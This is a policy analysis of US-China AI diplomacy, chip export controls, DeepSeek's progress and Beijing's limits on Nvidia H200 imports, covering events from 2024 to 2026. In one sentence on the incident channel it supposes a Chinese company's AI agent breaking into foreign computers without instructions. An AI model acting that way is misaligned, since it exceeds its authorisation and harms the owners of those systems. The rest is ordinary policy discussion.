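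The Lima statement required little of either side, though. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and RSIS notes that in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and each would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", since he can think of no other military use in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

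### Beijing: what "not discussed" rests on

The claim that chips were not discussed at the May 2026 summit comes mainly from the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. He told Bloomberg that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Fudan University quotes a softer version from Bloomberg's television channel, in which the controls were "not a major topic of discussion". In one conversation with reporters, President Trump said first that the issue "didn't come up", and then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that".

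Chips were probably not a main item, but they may have come up briefly. All the witnesses are American, and they had a reason to play the subject down because members of Congress were pressing for tighter controls. The participants were also well aware of the subject, since Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had joined the president's plane in Alaska and attended the welcome banquet.

The two leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, but official statements don't support reports that they signed a "safety pact". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. "Protocol" can mean a signed document. On May 19, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the leaders had held constructive exchanges and agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. Neither side announced a signature or published a text.

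Some of Bessent's other remarks also fit the lock-in reading fairly well. He said the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead", and that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance". He wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan article picks up on this, describing Washington as setting rules from a position of strength and competing over norms. Yet it welcomes the dialogue, partly because Bessent's protocol was aimed at terrorists and criminals and would not constrain either state. The article was written by three research assistants, who don't speak for the government, but it is a rare direct example of suspicion of the American motive combined with support for talks that leave China's own development alone.

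### New York and Washington: the incident channel

Trade negotiators ran the new dialogue when it began in New York on September 20. He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer for economic talks, and they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

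This is an odd place to discuss AI risk if Beijing wanted to keep the subject well away from chips. Its diplomats led the talks in 2024. The choice may have had more to do with Washington, where Bessent had become the administration's main voice on AI and China after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, moved to a lesser role in March.

Free Press Journal's *US Proposes AI Notification Mechanism With China For National Security Incidents* quotes Bessent as saying that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for incidents that affect national security. The New York talks also covered sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

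At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together, and they nearly match. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the two countries have agreed to discuss machines more capable than people. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists outcomes on subjects including tariffs, coal, rare earths and military communications, but no movement on chips.

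It is still unclear how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to count or what each side would have to report. The published texts don't settle whether Beijing would have to call Washington, or how soon, if a Chinese company's AI agent broke into computers abroad without instructions. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

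### Restrictions return before Shenzhen

The quiet ended on October 20, when the Chinese commerce ministry protested against a US order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and against US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. In the same statement, it asked the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The dispute was not about chips, but the ministry seems to have wanted the dialogue to cover restrictions as well as risks.

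Washington issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 16. That day a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, criticised "closed and exclusive" circles but said the two sides were still in contact about the leaders' meeting, as China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reported. On November 17 the foreign and commerce ministries both complained that the chip rule went against what the two countries had agreed. Xinhua quotes the Foreign Ministry as referring to "common understandings", and Global Times quotes the commerce ministry as referring to a "consensus" between the leaders. Neither ministry said which understanding covered chips. Perhaps Beijing had taken the general truce to mean that Washington would add no major new controls.

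Xi met Trump anyway, for about an hour, on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had discussed "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned the same day against regulation that could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue planned for November took place.

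The Shenzhen meeting is the best evidence that new controls do not stop the two governments from talking about AI. But Xi had other reasons to go ahead with it. He was hosting a regional summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a trade truce due to expire on January 10, 2027, and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Cancelling over chips would have put all of that at risk. A separate meeting on AI, with nothing else at stake, might have been easier to drop.

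### Why chips faded from view

Beijing separates AI risk from chips in a loose sense, because it has joined risk talks without demanding that Washington first relax the controls. But it did the same in Geneva and Lima, so this can't explain a change between 2024 and 2026. A stricter separation, in which Chinese officials keep technology restrictions out of AI talks altogether, would explain the change, but the commerce ministry's October statement and the decision to hold the talks among trade negotiators count against it. The Fudan article also links the two issues, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

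The other explanation is that Beijing no longer needs relief from the controls. Trivium China, a research firm, drew this conclusion from the May summit, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) likewise refers to "reduced urgency". By then, China was itself restricting purchases of American chips. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and the controls push them to do so, it has less reason to ask for an end to the controls at a summit.

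Beijing's threat of countermeasures in November can be reconciled with this view, although a government that doesn't need American chips seems to have little reason to make such a threat over them. Trivium China had already said that Beijing would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington did not dramatically escalate them. The November rule also threatened Chinese companies' access to computing they rent abroad, where data centres can hold better chips than Washington lets China buy. Beijing could care a good deal about losing access to the machines in Malaysia even if it cared little about importing H200s.

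The second explanation is better supported if it is narrowed to the claim that by May 2026 Beijing could tolerate the controls then in place. I would not put much weight on this claim, though, because it rests largely on American officials' account that one subject did not come up at one summit.

Neither explanation accounts for why the talks resumed. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption to Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026, that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Five weeks later the leaders met in Beijing. Both governments had a more concrete reason to talk than they'd had in Geneva, because such a model could help criminals attack banks in either country.

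### Limits on capability remain untested

Nothing the two countries have agreed so far changes their relative positions in AI. A country that is behind loses nothing by exchanging views, warning its rival of an accident or keeping a human in charge of its missiles. A cap on training compute is different because it could keep that country behind. No public account of the six meetings mentions a proposal for such a cap, so Beijing's willingness to talk is little evidence of how it would respond to one. Chinese leaders could firmly hold the lock-in reading and still have agreed to every item in the table.

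McGuire expects the Chinese government to refuse because he argues it would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some of them blame Soviet concessions to the United States for weakening the Soviet position. This is the lock-in reading applied to weapons. However, McGuire is arguing for tighter controls, and he paraphrases the strategists without naming them. China has also accepted a limit before while it was behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after 45 nuclear tests of its own and more than 1,000 American ones, although neither country has ratified the treaty.

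MacCarthy and Schonander are much friendlier to the dialogue, but they also want to keep such limits out of it for now. They warn that if American negotiators used the talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models, Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country shares its methods for testing and controlling models and neither makes its own restraint depend on the other's. Parallel action would avoid provoking Beijing's suspicion, but neither country would make the conditional offer that could test it.

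## How did DeepSeek and the narrowing gap change the Chinese view?

Chinese officials were complaining about the chip controls well before any Chinese model came close to the best American models. Then, in the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, published two that nearly matched them. Many people in both countries concluded that the controls had failed, but Chinese developers, reportedly including DeepSeek's founder, still said they were short of compute in 2026.

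### Two models and a price tag

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which greatly reduces computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's connection to other chips, and could legally sell it in China until the rules changed in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves data between chips while the chips are still calculating, so that a slow connection wastes less time.

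The famous figure for V3's cost comes from a simple multiplication. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and the engineers assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

That is the cost of one successful training run on rented chips. The engineers said it excludes their earlier research and experiments with designs and data. It also excludes salaries and what the company paid for its own chips.

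The second model, R1, followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek gave V3 further training that rewarded correct answers, which taught it to reason at length before replying, as OpenAI's o1 already did. This stage cost only about $294,000 more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and people downloaded them 10.9 million times from one website alone.

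In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. That meant they needed four times the compute for the same result, with fewer chips to supply it. V3 came out of the effort to close that gap.

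### Did the controls fail?

R1's release temporarily reduced the value of American technology companies by more than a trillion dollars, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. If a model like this could be built with $6 million and some second-rate chips, perhaps nobody needed so many of the best ones. On January 29, 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might even be speeding China up, because its engineers had responded to scarcity by learning to use chips more efficiently. Chinese spokespeople, who already insisted that containment was bound to fail, could now cite R1 as a famous example.

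Some evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese developers do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per American project. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the controls spurred China to develop substitutes for foreign technology.

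This evidence supports the claim about self-reliance better than the claim about failure. Jin and colleagues describe an association, and China was promoting open-source software before the chip controls began. A turn towards efficiency also doesn't show whether Chinese models are better than they would have been with plenty of chips, and Liang thought the bans were holding him back.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion within days of R1's release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek had made the controls "even more existentially important". He accepted that V3 was impressive engineering but denied that its training cost was extraordinary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level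 of ability falls about fourfold each year, and that V3's weaker performance than the leading American models accounted for about another factor of two. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost eight times less than American models a year older, and he judged that V3 was on this trend at best.

The more important disagreement is about how cheaper training affects the value of chips. Investors had assumed developers would need fewer chips. Amodei replied that companies put whatever they save into training a better model, so an efficiency gain is worth most to whoever has the most chips. DeepSeek strengthened this argument by publishing its methods, which American companies could then apply on much larger clusters. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought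 well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many, even if tens of thousands slipped through.

V3 is also a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Washington had let Nvidia sell, so its success reflects the loophole in the 2022 rule more than the 2023 revision that closed it. Data centres keep their chips for years, and the revision had been in force for just over a year when V3 appeared.

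But Amodei runs a competitor, and part of his case relies on a doubtful figure. He argued that DeepSeek was not far behind American companies in its number of chips, citing a report that it had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's H100 generation, worth about $1 billion. Figures that later leaked from a DeepSeek investor meeting suggest that it had far fewer.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The capability gap is much smaller than the compute gap. Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, but their best models trail the best American ones by only months on most tests, or by a few percent on some.

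Stanford HAI puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent as of March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes are turned into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under the usual chess formula, that 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The point gap is more informative than the percentage, which depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage to 1.6 without changing how often voters preferred either model.

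The gap has narrowed unevenly. In February 2025, R1 came within 5 points, or 0.4 percent, of the top American model, so China was further behind on this measure a year later. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) nevertheless reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3 percent, "the lowest on record".

Estimates in months need a different method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows one from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

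p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the odds of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solving a given task were about 14 times the DeepSeek model's. On a task where the DeepSeek model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

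Others have produced estimates for later models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model only on hacking tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, places Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on two general indexes. One, by the firm Artificial Analysis, is weighted heavily towards short coding and agent tasks. The other, by Epoch AI, adjusts for the difficulty of each test, much as CAISI's method does.

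| Chinese model | Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US government tests | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government tests | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | British government hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
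| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

All of these figures measure the time since American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. Reaching today's American level can take China longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That is 11 months, about twice the backward-looking figure, though the fastest Chinese companies might get there by the end of 2026. On the Epoch AI index the Chinese trend never crosses the American one, while on the Artificial Analysis index it does so in late 2027.

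Kimi K3 had the strongest effect on American opinion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it trailed the best American models at hacking. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

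GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, looks closer to the frontier in these areas. Z.ai said the model outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an independent test of difficult software projects. KrASIA added that this did not make GLM-5.3 the stronger model overall.

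### Why the gap can look smaller than it is

Developers choose which test results to publish, and public tests leak into training data, so a model may have seen the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with the best American models on high-school mathematics competitions, where nearly every strong model scores above 90 percent. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept secret, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

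Rankings of public models compare China's best with something less than America's best, because Chinese companies tend to publish their best models quickly and American companies hold more back. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks fear of misuse and legal uncertainty kept even stronger American models off the market that summer, and adds that American companies' longer safety testing may hide another month of the lead. Free models also attract enormous numbers of users, and it is easy to mistake that popularity for technical leadership.

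Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers or having the stronger model grade its work, can narrow the measured gap without giving the follower the same ability to invent. It costs much less than discovering how to produce such answers. Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced large-scale distillation to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it contributes. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, when distillation may have increased. They could also have improved faster because following is easier than leading, or because companies train for widely watched tests.

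The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. This is plausible because a developer can copy only the answers a stronger model gives, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests.

Even so, much of the narrowing is real. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* cites regular reports from AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to work with. Frontier researchers would be unlikely to keep using a model that was good only at tests.

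### Developers still want chips

Some Chinese developers are more pessimistic than the Chinese press. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said at a Beijing meeting in early 2026 that the gap with American models "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. The newspaper cited restricted chips and limited capital as continuing constraints.

Liang was apparently blunter in private. Minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting began to circulate in July 2026. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang had said all the differences with the United States in talent, models and applications were due to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute, and hoped to narrow the gap to three to six months.

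DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are authentic. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company then suspended a funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments to investors. This makes it more likely that he said something similar. He was also asking for money to buy computing capacity, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. The delay he gave was longer than the US government's estimate for his company's model, and many times longer than the two months implied by the tests DeepSeek chose to publish.

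If the figures are right, they help explain how a large compute gap can coexist with a small capability gap. On Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year, a company that waits 12 to 18 months needs only a quarter to an eighth of the original compute. To get down to a twentieth, DeepSeek would have to cut that by a further factor of 2.5 to 5 through its own efficiency. DeepSeek is unusually good at following, which takes far fewer chips than getting ahead would.

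According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100-family chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 that Amodei cited eighteen months earlier, unless many of the 50,000 were weaker chips or belonged to DeepSeek's parent company. If DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until the spring of 2026, it was much more constrained than Amodei thought, which would make its engineering more impressive and strengthen Liang's complaint.

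Money has also become a constraint. DeepSeek had just raised about $7 billion, but Liang reportedly said that even if the company spent all of it on compute, it could not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. He said that Huawei's newest systems were comparable with Nvidia's in price and performance, and that the main difficulty was making enough of them.

The latest forecast is worse for China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months because of the export controls, immature domestic chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

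### What this does to an offer of restraint

Catching up gives China less reason to want a deal. In 2023, when American models had a large lead, a pause on both sides would at least have stopped China from falling further behind. By 2026 DeepSeek's leadership expected to narrow the gap just by continuing its work. China's progress also changed how some Chinese commentators explained American motives. By September 2026 they were saying that Americans wanted to slow down because China was catching up, which would have sounded absurd before DeepSeek.

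American companies had made this easy to believe. In his 2025 essay Amodei described a "bipolar" world in which China gets millions of chips, and a "unipolar" one in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI. He preferred the unipolar world and thought a temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI. He added that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in medicine and science. In 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the United States and its allies could still "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", according to The American Bazaar. The report was about chips and distillation, but when Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, Chinese readers had good reason to connect the two.

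Neither Liang nor Tang has publicly proposed trading restraint for chips, though a country short of compute might accept some limits to get them. The shortage is real, and Beijing's protest in November over remote access to chips suggests that the government cares about it too. But Liang reportedly wants more compute to narrow the gap, and the minutes describe a path to human-level AI that includes a stage of self-improvement. If an offer of more chips came with a cap on training, he couldn't use them to catch up.

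On the public evidence, catching up has affected China's response to talk of restraint more than the chip shortage has. It seems to have made China more confident rather than more suspicious, since the ministries' account of American motives has barely changed since 2022. The lock-in reading is also harder to defend if the best Chinese models really are only 3 percent behind, because freezing both countries' models where they stand would preserve very little. The lead worth locking in would be the one in compute, but by 2026 the Chinese government was restricting purchases of the American chips that its developers said they needed.

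## Why has Beijing held back from buying chips it had asked for?

Washington reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia twice, first for the H20 in the summer of 2025 and then for the much stronger H200 that December. Both times the Chinese government discouraged or blocked most purchases. Chinese ministries had spent three years demanding an end to the controls, and Chinese developers were asking for chips, but the two groups turned out to want different things.

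### The H20: restricted, released, refused

The H20 only just fitted within the American rules. Its score of 2,368 is slightly below 2,400, the threshold at which a chip of its density would have faced even the lighter notification procedure. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models.

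In April 2025 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself and promised licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that month that the United States would not sell China its best chips, and aimed to sell enough to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, and called the H20 obsolete.

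On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip or switch it off. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator published no evidence. In August Chinese officials advised companies not to buy the H20, especially for government work.

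Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so Brookings slightly overstates the case when it concludes that Nvidia never sold any after the reversal. But that amount is trivial compared with the billions it had earned from the chip earlier, and Nvidia stopped making it.

### A better chip, on new terms

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, called the decision a concession to Beijing that would strengthen the Chinese military. It also mentioned reports that Beijing would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes.

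Under a January 2026 rule, officials now review each application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. A maker's sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half its sales to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Since the chips come from Taiwan, bringing them to the United States for testing also let Washington collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

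The table compares the two chips with Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, and with Huawei's Ascend 910C. The scores use the American formula from 2022.

| Chip | Score | Memory | Memory speed | Position in China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Out of production |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | On sale, in short supply |
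| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | US licences available, Chinese permission needed |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | Washington refuses sales |

The H200's performance score is 6.7 times the H20's, but its memory is only a fifth faster. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while a chip answering users spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory. The H20 was therefore decent for running models but poor for training them, while the H200 is good at both.

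Washington still withheld Nvidia's more powerful chips. The B200 scores more than twice as high as the H200, and by November 2026 Nvidia was shipping an even newer generation, Rubin. Huawei's chip also comes fairly close to the H200 on paper, although Nvidia's more mature software widens the gap in practice.

### What Chinese companies received

By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's figures, puts the approvals at 272,000 AI chips by that month. The Pentagon lists some of the approved buyers as helping the Chinese military. Brookings found that Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China by mid-May. After his summit with Xi, Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because they wanted to develop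 their own chips.

The obstacle was that buyers needed a Chinese licence as well as an American one. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

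In July Beijing relented a little. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total might be less than 200,000, while a single American data centre can use more than 400,000 of the stronger Blackwell chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) noted that the total was also less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although Washington had by then licensed more buyers.

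The first sizeable shipments came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many chips. Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

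Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the end of August it had still expected no data-centre revenue from China, as *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported. The products were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If they were all H200s, at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, China bought between 80,000 and 96,000 chips. Chinese companies already owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s, so the purchase added less than a tenth to that total. The sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

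On November 17 Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. That does not establish that Beijing had blocked purchases again, because Nvidia may have delivered everything its customers had permission to import, and either government could have held up the next batch. Nvidia's August forecast was also zero, which is another reason not to read too much into the November one.

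### Making room for Chinese chips

The most obvious explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. This fits well with the government's cap on the number of imports and the requirement that companies explain why a Chinese chip won't meet their needs.

The problem with the simple explanation is that Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out the H200 doesn't increase its sales this year and only leaves Chinese developers with less compute.

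The policy makes more sense as a long-term investment. A chip factory takes years to build, and its investors want to know that it will have customers when it opens. Software is also a problem, because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing AI code for Nvidia's chips, and much of it needs rewriting or tuning before it runs well on Huawei's. Few companies will do that work while they can get Nvidia chips, and until they do, Huawei's chips will remain harder to use. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, argues that large H200 purchases would weaken the incentive to adapt. DeepSeek has already optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips.

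Brookings compares Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips with its treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s the authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and agreed to open the market, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024 and Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026. Merchants put up with worse service for years while UnionPay caught up.

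Holding back makes sense only if China can tolerate being behind in AI for a while. If the leading systems help to build their successors, as Dario Amodei expects, a country that trails could fall further and further behind. A government that shared his view and thought the next two years decisive would probably import every H200 it could get. Beijing's decision to hold back is therefore some evidence that its leaders expect a long contest, in which spreading good-enough AI through the economy matters more than having the best model. The evidence is weak, because they may simply overestimate how soon Huawei will catch up.

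The July decision shows the policy's limits. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of compute for training while domestic chipmakers improved. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. A government concerned about both the shortage and its domestic chipmakers would be expected to set a cap, which lets in enough chips to help a few leading developers but too few to spare the rest from switching to Chinese chips. The decision also undermines Brookings' suggestion, made a month earlier, that Chinese companies do not need American chips.

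### Would distrust be enough?

Beijing had good reason to think that Washington might withdraw its permission to sell the chips. The H20 went from legal to restricted to legal again within about three months. Brookings thinks Chinese officials concluded that if their companies learned to build competitive models on the H200, Washington would cut off access to that chip too.

But distrust alone would be a reason to buy more. A chip keeps working after the export licence expires, so a buyer who expects to lose access should stock up beforehand. Distrust is a reason to refuse only if a company would come to rely on something that needs regular replacement. AI hardware does, because each generation is so much better than the last. A company that built its business on the H200 in 2026 would want the successor in 2028 and would need Washington's permission to buy it. Fear of dependence and the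 wish to promote Huawei therefore reinforce each other, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

Lutnick's remark about addiction must have made things worse, since Chinese officials had now heard from a member of the American cabinet that the sales served to keep China dependent. Brookings, which opposes the controls, describes the aim of the H200 decision similarly, as getting Chinese companies hooked on second-rate Nvidia chips so that they never develop good ones of their own.

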